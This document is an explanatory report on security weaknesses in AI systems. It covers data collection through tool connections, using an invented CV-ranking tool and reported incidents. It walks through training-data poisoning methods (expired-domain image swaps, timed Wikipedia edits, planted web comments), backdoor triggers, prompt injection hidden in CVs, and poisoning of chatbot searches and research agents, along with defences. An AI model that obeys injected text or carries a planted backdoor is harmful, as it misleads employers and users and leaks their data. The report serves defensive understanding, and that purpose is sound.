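# Security weaknesses in AI systems from data collection to interoperability, and the EU duties that apply to them

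## The stages of an AI system's life and how each can be attacked

AI security is the branch of computer security that deals with people who try to manipulate AI systems, steal from them or disable them. Many of the weaknesses are common to all software, because an AI system runs on servers, relies on passwords and includes other people's code. Machine learning adds newer ones, because a model learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by engineers, so anyone who can influence the data can influence how the model behaves.

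Attacks on AI systems can be grouped by when they happen. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US standards institute NIST, mainly separates attacks during a model's training from attacks during its later use. *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), an early overview by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, divides the life cycle into twelve phases. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses eight and treats each as a security boundary. Five stages cover most of the life cycle: data collection, data sharing, training, deployment, and connection to other software.

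### A tool that ranks job applicants

In an invented example, a software company, the developer, sells a tool that ranks job applicants. An employer uploads a job advertisement and the CVs it received, and the tool returns a score for each candidate and a ranked list. The tool is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce more text. Another company, the model builder, made the model, and the developer adapted it on computers rented from a cloud provider. This arrangement is ordinary. According to *ResumeShield* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on such tools, language models increasingly do the first pass of candidate screening.

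Security engineers try to protect three properties of a system: confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a training text for data protection officers, gives the standard definitions. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can access information, so the tool loses it if a stranger obtains the applicants' home addresses. Integrity means that information stays accurate and nobody alters it without permission. A candidate who uses a trick to climb from fortieth place to third violates it. Availability means that the system works when its authorised users need it. The tool lacks it if no ranking appears on the morning the shortlist is due.

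If the tool's upload page lets one applicant open another applicant's file, that flaw is a vulnerability, a weakness that lets someone make a system do, reveal or lose something it should not. A threat is the harmful event that the flaw makes possible, such as a rival recruiter copying every CV. NIST's *security incident* entry describes an incident as an event that actually or potentially endangers confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a near miss can count. Most of the definitions collected under NIST's *vulnerability* entry also cover weak procedures, so a developer who never cancels a departed employee's password has a vulnerability even if the code has no faults.

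That password is a credential, as are the keys and tokens that prove to a system who is asking for access. "Token" has two unrelated meanings in this field. An access token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password, and anyone with a copy can usually get in. A text token is the unit in which a language model processes text, often a short word or part of a longer one.

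### Data collection

A model learns from a training corpus, the body of text assembled for it. The model builder copied most of its corpus from public web pages, and the developer later added job advertisements found online. The website owners hold the originals. When the two companies copy this text, which strangers wrote, it crosses a trust boundary, a point where data, code or commands pass from a party that an organisation does not control into a system that it does control.

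At this stage, an attacker can place content in the training data to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants, which is called poisoning. An attacker might, for example, want the ranking tool to keep favouring graduates of one training company. The attacker need not break into anything, since it may be enough to control a page that the model builder copies. Vassilev and colleagues point out that many data collections are lists of links to other people's servers, so usually no single organisation controls everything that a large model learns from.

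Harm can also occur without an attacker. If the training data includes applicants' old CVs collected from the web, the model may memorise and later repeat the personal details in them.

### Data sharing

A model can learn little from public text about which candidates an employer invites to interview, so the developer asks several employers for past applications and records of who got an interview. It sends some of the applications to a contractor, whose staff mark the strong and weak points of each CV. The employer, the developer, the contractor and at least one cloud provider now all hold copies of those CVs.

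Organisations that share records often share credentials too, because each party needs access to the place where the records are stored. A thief who steals a contractor's access token can read whatever the contractor could read, which is a loss of confidentiality. If the token also permits changes, the thief can poison the data, for example by marking rejected candidates as successful. An employer's own precautions therefore achieve little if a contractor is careless with its copy of the records. One way to avoid sharing raw records is federated learning, in which several data holders train one model together and exchange only model updates, though the updates have their own weaknesses.

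### Training

Training has two rounds. In the first, pretraining, a program splits the corpus into text tokens and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The program compares each prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to improve the next prediction. A model can have hundreds of billions of weights, and after enough repetitions they hold everything it has learned. In the second round, fine-tuning, the developer continues training the same weights on a much smaller dataset, here the marked CVs, until the model scores applicants the way the employers want.

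The developer thus receives weights from the model builder and training software from many authors, while the cloud provider runs the machines. Each delivery crosses a trust boundary. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker compromises one of these deliveries to reach the developer through something the developer relies on. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that a downloaded model can come with code that runs as soon as someone loads it, so the attacker may gain immediately. The gain may also come later, because an attacker who controls the weights or part of the data can install a backdoor, which is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the ranking tool, the trigger could be an odd phrase under "hobbies" that sends any candidate to the top of the list.

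Third, an attacker could steal the model's weights. These are valuable in themselves, and a private copy lets the attacker test attacks until one works.

### Deployment

Once the tool is on sale, the developer holds the model, the employer holds the applications, and strangers write the CVs, so every CV crosses a trust boundary. The tool combines the developer's instructions ("score this candidate against the advertisement") with the text of each CV and passes both to the model. If the model treats a sentence in the CV as an instruction, the applicant has carried out a prompt injection.

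Some job applicants hide text in their CVs to influence automated screening. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ and found text concealed from human readers in about 1% of them. More than nine in ten of the concealed passages held no explicit instruction, only things like extra skills or invented experience, which suit older keyword matching just as well. If prompt injection means text that works as an instruction, the share drops to less than roughly one CV in a thousand, or fewer than about 200 in the collection.

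A count of attempts also doesn't measure how often they work. In the controlled experiments of *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026), even brief self-promotional text could move a candidate up the ranking. The advantage was greatest when the candidates were close in quality and few of them cheated, and it shrank and finally collapsed as more did. Occasionally a weaker applicant overtook a stronger one, mainly near the cut-off, where a ranking matters most. DeepSeek-V3.2 responded to both self-praise and outright instructions, whereas self-praise had little effect on GPT-4o-mini, which responded more to instructions. Neither is a leading model any longer, so the overall pattern is probably more reliable than the size of any one effect.

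Integrity is the obvious target for an applicant, but a CV can also threaten availability. A short injected text can make a model carry out a long, pointless task before it answers, as Vassilev and colleagues describe, and enough CVs containing such text would delay the shortlist. The tool's own customers can threaten confidentiality. By putting many questions to a finished model, a user can sometimes work out whether a particular record was in its training data. A manager using a hiring tool could learn this way that a member of staff has been applying elsewhere.

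### Connections to other software

An employer soon wants the tool to look up earlier applications and invite people to interview, as well as produce a list, so it connects the tool to its applicant database, the recruiters' calendars and the company email. A different company may run each of these systems. The tool holds a credential for every one, receives data from them and sends them commands. Many AI applications make such connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking them to outside tools and data sources.

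The attacker may now be able to do anything the employer has allowed the tool to do. A request in a CV for the other candidates' files is harmless if the tool can only print a score, but it may cause a leak if the tool can search the database and send email. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang regard this as the most dangerous pattern in connected AI systems. In this pattern, traditionally called the confused deputy, someone without authority tricks a program into using its authority on their behalf.

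### Software faults and properties of learned models

The flaw in the upload page is an ordinary software fault. A programmer finds where the code fails to check who owns a file, adds the check, tests it and releases a new version. Installing that version removes the fault permanently.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on websites, but it cannot be fixed the same way. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Carelessly built websites inserted visitors' text directly into a command, so a visitor could type SQL and have the database run it. Developers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C uses a CV-scoring tool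 to explain why this fix does not work for prompt injection. A language model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of text tokens and computes a likely next token from all of them. Developers can train the model to give priority to its instructions, mark the CV as untrusted or screen it for suspicious wording. Each of these makes an attack less likely to succeed, but none separates instructions from data as the database does.

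David C writes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that gives this view some support. It holds that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, there are prompts that bring it out, so training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it leaves the model open to attack. But the result does not establish how hard those prompts are to find, and a defence that makes the search longer and harder is still worth having.

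A backdoor is also part of the learned model, stored somewhere in billions of weights, so the developer can't remove it by deleting a line of code. The developer could retrain the model without the poisoned documents if it could identify them and afford the retraining. More fine-tuning might not remove the backdoor, since researchers have built backdoors that survived both fine-tuning and safety training.

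Engineers can limit the damage from a misled model by changing the code around it. David C relays a simple rule that while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party has. An applicant has no right to search the employer's database, so the tool should not be able to search it while handling the applicant's CV. The model remains as easy to mislead as before, and with so few rights the tool cannot look up earlier applications or book the interview by itself.

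### Why an early fault can stay hidden

Suppose the hobbies backdoor entered the ranking tool during pretraining, two years before the first sale. The developer tests the tool before release and finds nothing, because the test CVs are unlikely to contain the trigger. If the trigger occurs in a fraction *p* of ordinary CVs and the test uses *n* of them, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If one CV in a million contains the trigger and the test uses 10,000, that chance is about 1%. The attacker can reduce it further by choosing a rarer trigger. Even if the trigger did appear, the developer would see one strange score among 10,000.

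Inspection does not help much either. Nobody can yet read a model's weights the way people read source code, and a corpus of trillions of tokens is too large to check by hand. Sometimes the fault is inactive in the version the developer examines. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on quantization, which rounds a model's weights so that it needs fewer computing resources. In these attacks, the model appears harmless until its weights are rounded.

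Dividing the work between companies makes this worse. The model builder has no access to the employer's CVs or the employer to the training corpus, so each company tests its own part and trusts that the rest is sound. Some weaknesses also do little harm until circumstances change. If a tool that only prints scores follows instructions found in a CV, the harm is small, and the employer may discover the weakness only after connecting the tool to email.

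### The two EU laws

The Data Act is an EU regulation on access to data and on moving data and services between suppliers. It binds cloud providers, among others, and especially the source provider, the one a customer is leaving.

The AI Act is an EU regulation that sets its strictest product requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include recruitment tools. It applies to both providers and deployers. The provider (here the developer) develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer (here the employer) uses the system professionally.

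## Data collection and text planted on public web pages

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could already change the training data, and examined the damage that would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied whether an outsider could get anything into the data in the first place, and found two cheap ways to do it.

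### Swapped images and timed edits

Split-view poisoning exploits datasets distributed as lists of links, such as LAION-400M, which contains some 400 million image addresses and captions. Users download the images from the original websites, sometimes years after the list was published, when some of the domain names have expired. Anyone can buy an expired domain and serve a different image at the listed address, so the user receives something the curator never saw. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M. New lists are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release $1,000 would have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images. Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

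The other attack, frontrunning, exploits the schedule on which Wikipedia's articles are copied. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, so a malicious edit made at a random time is usually gone before anyone copies the article. But developers train on the complete copies that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, and the software that made them went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues could therefore predict when it would reach a given article, mostly to within about half an hour. An edit made just before then stays in the copy permanently, even if an editor removes it from the live site minutes later. After allowing for edits made too late or undone before the article was copied, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They acknowledge that Wikipedia would probably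 block anyone who tried this on such a scale.

Nobody seems to have used the domain trick. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of it in two datasets and found none.

The main defence against swapped images is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash. If the curator publishes a hash with every address, the downloader can discard images that no longer match. Six datasets now do this, and Carlini and colleagues added a checking option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. However, the check also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize and recompress pictures, which changes their hashes. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those still matched their original hashes. A looser fingerprint that ignores resizing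 would keep more pictures, but attackers can craft images that pass that check.

Carlini and colleagues proposed copying Wikipedia's articles in random order, or holding each copy back while trusted editors correct it. They estimated that editors would catch about 90% of malicious edits if the copy were held for a day, compared with 50% if it were held for five minutes.

These remedies need either a trusted original to compare against or a trusted editor, and most of the web has neither.

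### From a comment box to a training corpus

Many model builders start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's collection of web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts its size at over 300 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion added each month. Some of those pages have comment sections, where people can add text to a site they don't own. Propagandists already use automated accounts to post comments for human readers. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines how often such comments would end up in a training corpus.

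They call their method HalfLife. It estimates the inclusion probability, the chance that text planted on a web page ends up in a finished training corpus, as a product of three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor counts only the pages that passed the step before.

A page is *injectable* if an outsider can add text to it. Graf and colleagues searched the code of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl for traces of known comment systems and found comments on 3.4% of the pages.

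*Captured* means that the planted text survives extraction, in which a program strips menus, buttons and page code and keeps the readable text. Graf and colleagues took saved copies of pages, replaced the existing comments with their own, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran an extraction program that the makers of several open corpora use. The planted text survived extraction in 71.9% of cases. They also posted comments to a WordPress site on their own machines to confirm that a comment submitted in the normal way appears in the extracted text.

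A page is *not filtered* if it then passes the checks used to select training data. Graf and colleagues used the published filters of Dolma 3, an open training corpus. One set of rules rejects pages that are too short, too repetitive or on a list of blocked addresses, and 28.8% of pages passed it. A language check kept 40.4% of those as English, and a program that scores writing quality kept 47.1% of the remainder. About 5.5% of pages passed all three.

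| Step | Share that passes | Pages left from 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted text survives extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The product 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 is about 0.13%, or one inclusion per roughly 750 attempts. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference, but the measured factors support the lower figure.

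An "attempt" here targets a randomly chosen page, and most pages have no comment section. An attacker who skips those has a much better chance, about 4% per comment (0.719 × 0.055). Getting 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, the number that earlier experiments found sufficient for a backdoor, takes attempts on about 186,000 random pages. Only about 6,300 of those attempts end in a posted comment, a number that automated posting could manage.

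The 3.4% is also a generous estimate because it counts every page with comments, including those that require an account to post. In a separate, larger tally by Graf and colleagues, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) accepted posts without an account. If an attacker used only such pages, and they passed the later steps at the same rate as the rest, the inclusion probability would drop to about 0.03%, or one in 3,300.

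This affects the paper's comparison with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. At 0.13%, comment sections would offer an attacker about twice as much of the corpus as Wikipedia, but at 0.03% they would offer less than half as much. The 0.13% is also a share of crawled pages before filtering, whereas the 0.067% is a share of the corpus. Both are upper limits, which an attacker would reach only by commenting on every available page or editing every article. It is safer to conclude that the two routes are of broadly similar size, although a single community of editors watches Wikipedia, while the comment sections have thousands of separate owners.

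The wording of a comment seems to have little effect on whether it survives filtering. Dolma 3's filters score the whole page, and a few dozen words rarely change the score of a long article. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, close to the 5.5% for pages with planted comments. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite failed comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. An attacker would probably gain more by running the public filters first and commenting only on pages that pass, although nobody has measured how much.

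### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues then checked whether advertisements, which anyone can buy on thousands of sites at once, would work as well as comments, and found them useless. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before any of the page's programs run, and at that point an advertising slot is usually empty. Among more than a million slots, Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, which filled most of the slots, but the advertisements were mostly in separate frames that the crawler could not read. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, none of it written by an advertiser.

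The other check was whether rewriting removes poison. Some developers have a language model paraphrase web text into cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues planted several kinds of text in pages that had passed the filters and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia. Only 1.2% of the strings of random characters survived, and an odd trigger word of the kind a backdoor needs survived in 6.7% of documents. But plain claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%. Paraphrasing is supposed to preserve meaning, so a developer who rewrites everything is fairly safe from gibberish but likely to keep the false claims in ordinary prose that this attack plants.

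### How far the estimate can be trusted

Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites because doing so would have harmed the sites. Their simulation therefore leaves out moderators, spam filters and limits on automated posting, all of which would lower the true figure. It also assumes that the crawler visits the page after the comment appears and before anyone deletes it.

The English filter has the opposite effect, because it removed about 60% of the pages that reached it, and a developer building a multilingual model would keep many of those. Graf and colleagues also warn that an attacker could more easily saturate a language that has little text online.

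The biggest unknown is how closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Google filter their data, because they do not publish their filters. Their crawlers may also differ from Common Crawl. The 5.5% figure comes from one open pipeline, and a stricter one could bring it close to zero. So 0.13% is a reasonable rough figure for open English corpora, but little more than a guess for the best-known chatbots. Graf and colleagues separately tested whether the included text changes a model, using small models of their own.

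### Text that a chatbot looks up

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the ranking to people who asked, but Anthropic's Claude did not. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quoted the experiment in a blog post titled *Poisoning AI Training Data* and wrote that creating a website is all it takes to poison that data.

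The title of Germain's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* is misleading, because publishing a page does not change the weights of a finished model. A new page could hardly have passed through crawling, filtering and training in a day. Many chatbots search the web when a question goes beyond what they learned, then write an answer from the pages they find. Germain says he targeted these searches.

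The two routes call for different responses. Text that a chatbot looks up takes effect as soon as a search engine lists the page, and stops when the page disappears or drops in the search rankings. It also has to compete with other pages. Another journalist published a rival ranking with herself on top, but it failed. In *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain told Scientific American that his own claim probably had more coverage by then. Text learned in training takes months to have any effect, but deleting the page does not change a model already trained on it, and the user sees no link to check.

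A planted comment can work through both routes. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested three open-source research agents, programs that run many searches and write a report from the results. They found that the agents kept returning to the same few discussion pages on a topic. In a simulation, they added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the search result for one such page. When an agent received that result, its report mentioned the product or business 38–51% of the time. That rate is far higher than one inclusion in 750 attempts, so someone who wants quick results has little reason to target training data.

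Google now treats attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search results as spam, and may rank offending sites lower or remove them from the results. This helps with live searches but does not remove a page from a crawl that someone else has already made.

### Defences and their costs

A model builder can keep a provenance record for every document, listing its web address, the date it was copied, a hash of the text and, ideally, which parts came from the site's owner and which from visitors. If somebody later discovers a campaign to plant text, the builder can use these records to find the affected documents before training the next model. The records do not show whether a claim is true. Marking visitors' text separately requires changing the extraction step, because current programs usually merge an article and its comments into one block.

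Hashes help less with poisoned comments than with swapped images. A hash only shows that a file has not changed since the hash was computed, so if the comment was already on the page when the crawler arrived, the hash will match the poisoned text. Graf and colleagues suggest instead comparing copies of the same page from different crawls and treating newly added visitor text as riskier. The builder then has to obtain and compare several crawls, and most of the text this flags will be ordinary conversation.

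It could also drop comments altogether. This would keep text planted in comments out of the training data, but it would also remove first-hand advice and discussion that may appear nowhere else. How much this would hurt a model is unclear. When Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov blocked eight sites with user-written content from one research agent, the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They caution that the score is not very sensitive to where the information came from. The experiment also tested an agent's reports, so it may not show how removing comments from training data would affect a model.

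Filtering out strange text would probably make matters worse, because in the same study the snippets with planted text were on average more fluent than genuine ones. A filter that rejects clumsy writing would tend to discard real people's posts and keep the advertising. Having a language model read every page is more promising but takes a lot of computation. It would have required 33–61% more model calls for the research agents, and a training corpus has billions of pages.

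Source weighting means training more on trusted sites and less, or not at all, on doubtful ones. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe in *TildeOpen LLM* how their company, Tilde in Latvia, excluded sites linked to Russian state propaganda when it built a model for 34 European languages. These sites included the Pravda network, which published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood training data than to reach human readers. Similar material remained on other sites, so the researchers also sorted the Russian documents by topic and removed whole groups whose keywords concerned subjects such as geopolitics, history and war. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, presumably including some honest history. The researchers argue that the removal was justified because Russian law punishes dissent on these subjects, which already makes the Russian-language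 web one-sided.

*SWARM* (2026) is a collection of 2,183 search results in nine languages that trained readers checked for Russian propaganda. It supports the view that blocking sites is not enough. A blocklist missed most of the pages that supported a propaganda narrative, because mainstream sites carried such material too. Judging the content worked better but was far from reliable. The best language model had an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. Planted comments are even harder to deal with by weighting sources, since the attacker can choose a respectable page to put them on.

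Website owners can stop some planted text before crawlers collect it by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post and reviewing comments before they appear. WordPress ran on 85% of the pages with comments in Graf and colleagues' tally, so safer default settings in WordPress could close many of the open comment forms. Owners would have more moderation work and lose some comments, while much of the benefit would go to companies that copy their pages. Still, most owners have their own reasons to want less spam.

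## Data sharing and the Fireworks AI breach of October 2026

Many companies that offer AI features don't run the models themselves. They send data to a supplier with the necessary hardware and get back answers or a trained model. Fireworks AI, a Californian company founded in 2022, is one such supplier. It runs and trains open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, for more than 10,000 customers. In October 2026 criminals broke into Fireworks. Three of its customers, Uber (ride-hailing), Cursor (coding tools) and Notion (productivity software), lost data, each in a different way.

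### Two incidents at Fireworks

On 6 October Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Three days later, it said in its first bulletin that the intruder had reached environment variables (the settings a program reads when it starts) in a limited number of customer accounts. The security engineer Marc David notes in *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026) that these settings included API keys, the credentials one company's program uses to call another company's service. Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets.

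Fireworks revised that account on 9 November. It added billing information to the list and, for a smaller set of accounts, datasets and incomplete models, in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. The company also described a second incident, which Greig (2026) covers in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. On 23 October, someone attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, the intruder used that access to reach the machines, ran a program on them and accessed more customer data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, puts the number of files at tens of thousands.

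Fireworks blames a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, a trade known as LLMjacking. The buyers use the models and the victim gets the bill. Google's investigators have described cases in which that bill passed $100,000 in a single day. Thieves with this aim are looking mainly for access keys, so they may have taken Uber's driving licences incidentally.

The connection between the two incidents is still unclear. By mid-November Fireworks had not said how the intruder first obtained its credentials, and Marc David found no public statement confirming that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses. The date of Uber's loss places it in the first incident. Notion's loss fits the second better, because between 7 and 9 October Fireworks notified the customers affected by the first, but it did not contact Notion until 2 November. Cursor's loss could belong to either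 incident.

### Uber: valid credentials and no alarm

ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* quotes the filing in which Uber described its loss to Iowa's attorney general. On 7 October the attacker used the supplier's valid credentials to read cloud storage that Uber had set up for the supplier's work. The attacker took images of driving licences and the text extracted from them, including names, addresses and dates of birth. The credentials did not give access to any other Uber system.

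Uber's security team oversaw this storage and had switched on alerts, but none went off. Uber attributes this to the attacker's use of valid credentials and existing data flows. Such alerts detect unusual behaviour, and it is normal for a supplier to read the files it was hired to read. An alert based on the volume of copying might have detected the attack if the attacker copied files faster than Fireworks normally did.

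Fireworks noticed the misuse a day before anyone read Uber's data, but did not tell Uber until 9 October. Uber then cut the connection immediately. A general warning on that first day, before Fireworks knew which customers were affected, might also have prevented the theft.

Uber's statements differ on where the theft took place. In its letter to Californians, Uber said the attackers had entered its account with the supplier (Gil, *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup*). The Iowa filing places the data in storage that Uber managed. Both can be true if the account was connected to the storage, but they give different impressions of who was responsible for protecting the files. The reported number of victims rose as more states published figures. Early reports counted 7,870 people in three states, and a week after the filings *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride,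 Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) gave a total of over 149,000.

### Cursor: from a read-only key to a tampered extension

Cursor published its findings on 13 November. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, and Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) give the sequence:

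1. Cursor had issued Fireworks a key to a storage bucket, an online folder through which the two companies exchanged data. The key allowed reading only. The attacker obtained it from Fireworks and copied the contents.
2. The bucket held records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025. A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads, writes and runs code. The records came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps their data out of training. Some contained API credentials that nobody had masked.
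3. Those credentials let the attacker into online tools that Cursor used internally. The attacker found archived source code there, along with customer support messages and further credentials that customers had once sent to the support team.
4. A credential stolen from Cursor's internal systems allowed its holder to change the cache from which Cursor's marketplace delivers extensions, or add-on programs. On 29 October the attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension there.

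The altered copies were available under the extension's real name for about eleven hours. They contained code meant to give the attacker lasting remote access to each developer's computer. At most 5,000 users received a copy, but Le Monde Informatique notes that this figure counts possible deliveries and that the number of infections is unconfirmed. The remote access failed on most machines because the code had errors and lacked administrator rights. Anthropic's systems were not involved. For the developers, this was a supply-chain attack, like the one that reached the company Mercor through the software library LiteLLM.

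Cursor's monitoring detected unauthorised activity, and the company revoked the key it had given Fireworks. According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, the attackers already held the credential that could publish extensions. Revoking the key did not disable credentials they had already obtained with it. Cursor's first public statement, which CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reported on 30 October, covered only the extension. Customers learned about the session records two weeks later.

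### Notion: transcripts that the supplier should not have kept

Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product and to sort chats with its AI assistant into categories for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their teams use AI. The attackers obtained transcripts from Insights, affecting fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces.

Most of the transcripts had no label identifying the writer or the workspace, but the text could still identify them because it contained whatever people had typed. It also contained keys. Thomas reports in *Notion AI : des conversations exposées après le piratage d’un prestataire* that on 11 November Notion revoked the Notion keys it had found, and the next day it warned the companies that had issued the others.

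Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) gives Notion's timeline. On 2 November, Fireworks reported the theft of a small dataset, which at first appeared to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next day and deleted everything it had stored there, but the thieves still had their copy. Fireworks warned on 6 November that the dataset might contain real customer data and confirmed this on 8 November. If the theft took place on 24 October, the thieves had any keys in the transcripts for 18 days before Notion began revoking them.

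Notion says that Fireworks had agreed by contract not to keep Notion's data. Fireworks says that its inference service, which runs finished models, keeps no data by default and was not affected. Both statements could be true if the sorting for Insights ran on a different system that stored its input, but that is a guess. Notion did not explain in its notice why Fireworks still had the transcripts.

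### Copies, keys and logs

Uber's alerts were on and Notion's own systems were intact, but neither helped once the supplier was compromised. Shared data are at best as safe as they are with the weakest holder, and usually less safe, because every holder adds a risk. Suppose three companies each have a 1% chance of a breach in a given year and a fourth has a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one leaks the data is 1 − 0.99³ × 0.95, or about 7.8%. Fireworks also had its own suppliers, and the second incident came through one of them.

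Keys add to the damage of a breach when they give access to more than the job requires. In 2025, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI accidentally published one such key. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025), it gave access to at least 60 private models and still worked nearly two months after a security company had warned the employee. Cursor's key was much narrower and could only read one bucket, but it gave access to everything in that bucket, including records about a year old that Fireworks may no longer have needed.

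Records of AI use also contain secrets that nobody meant to share. A coding agent opens configuration files and prints the results of commands, so a key in one of those files can end up in the session record. People paste passwords into chats when they want help with a login problem. The company that stores these records may think of them as usage data and protect them less carefully than it would a list of passwords.

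A company that shares less data with its suppliers exposes less when one of them is breached. In November 2025 an attacker stole data from Mixpanel, which analysed visits to OpenAI's website for developers. The stolen data identified some customers, but OpenAI reported that it contained no chats, passwords or API keys.

### Which remedies would have worked

Judging by what the companies have disclosed, the standard remedies would have had these effects:

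| Remedy | Uber | Cursor | Notion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower keys | Smaller loss | Smaller loss, perhaps no tampered extension | No effect on the transcripts |
| Short-lived keys | Probably little effect | Would probably have broken the chain | Pasted keys might have expired |
| Network restrictions | Probably little effect | Might have broken the chain | No effect |
| Redaction before sharing | Little effect if the job needed the details | Would have broken the chain if complete | Would have removed keys, not conversations |
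| Retention limits | Smaller loss | Would probably have broken the chain | Would have prevented the loss if enforced |
| Customer-held encryption keys | Only if the thief could not use them | Only if the thief could not use them | Possibly |

The AI platform Hugging Face moved towards narrower access keys after a break-in in 2024. ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* describes its fine-grained tokens, which let a developer choose what each token can open and what its holder can do there. Uber and Cursor had already limited Fireworks to particular storage, but they could have exposed only the current batch of files. Fireworks seems to have had excess access of its own, since Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* lists removing unnecessary privileges among Fireworks' repairs.

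**Short-lived keys.** The credentials in Cursor's session records came mostly from 2025, so most were at least nine months old when the attacker found them. A 90-day limit would have made those useless. It would have helped Uber less, because an intruder inside a supplier's systems can often get a new key the same way the supplier's own programs do. Keys also have to expire quickly. The security company Wiz traced two keys stolen from other AI platforms that autumn. The thieves tested both within 30 minutes but began heavy use only after four days with one and seven with the other, according to a summary in Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). A key that lasted a day would have prevented most of the bills, though a thief can copy a lot of data in a day.

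**Network restrictions.** Cursor could have set its key to work only from Fireworks' network addresses. This would have stopped an attacker using the key from elsewhere, but not one working from inside Fireworks. Uber's filing seems to describe its own case as the latter. Restricting the marketplace cache looks more useful. If the cache had accepted changes only from Cursor's release system, the stolen credential alone would not have been enough to replace the extension.

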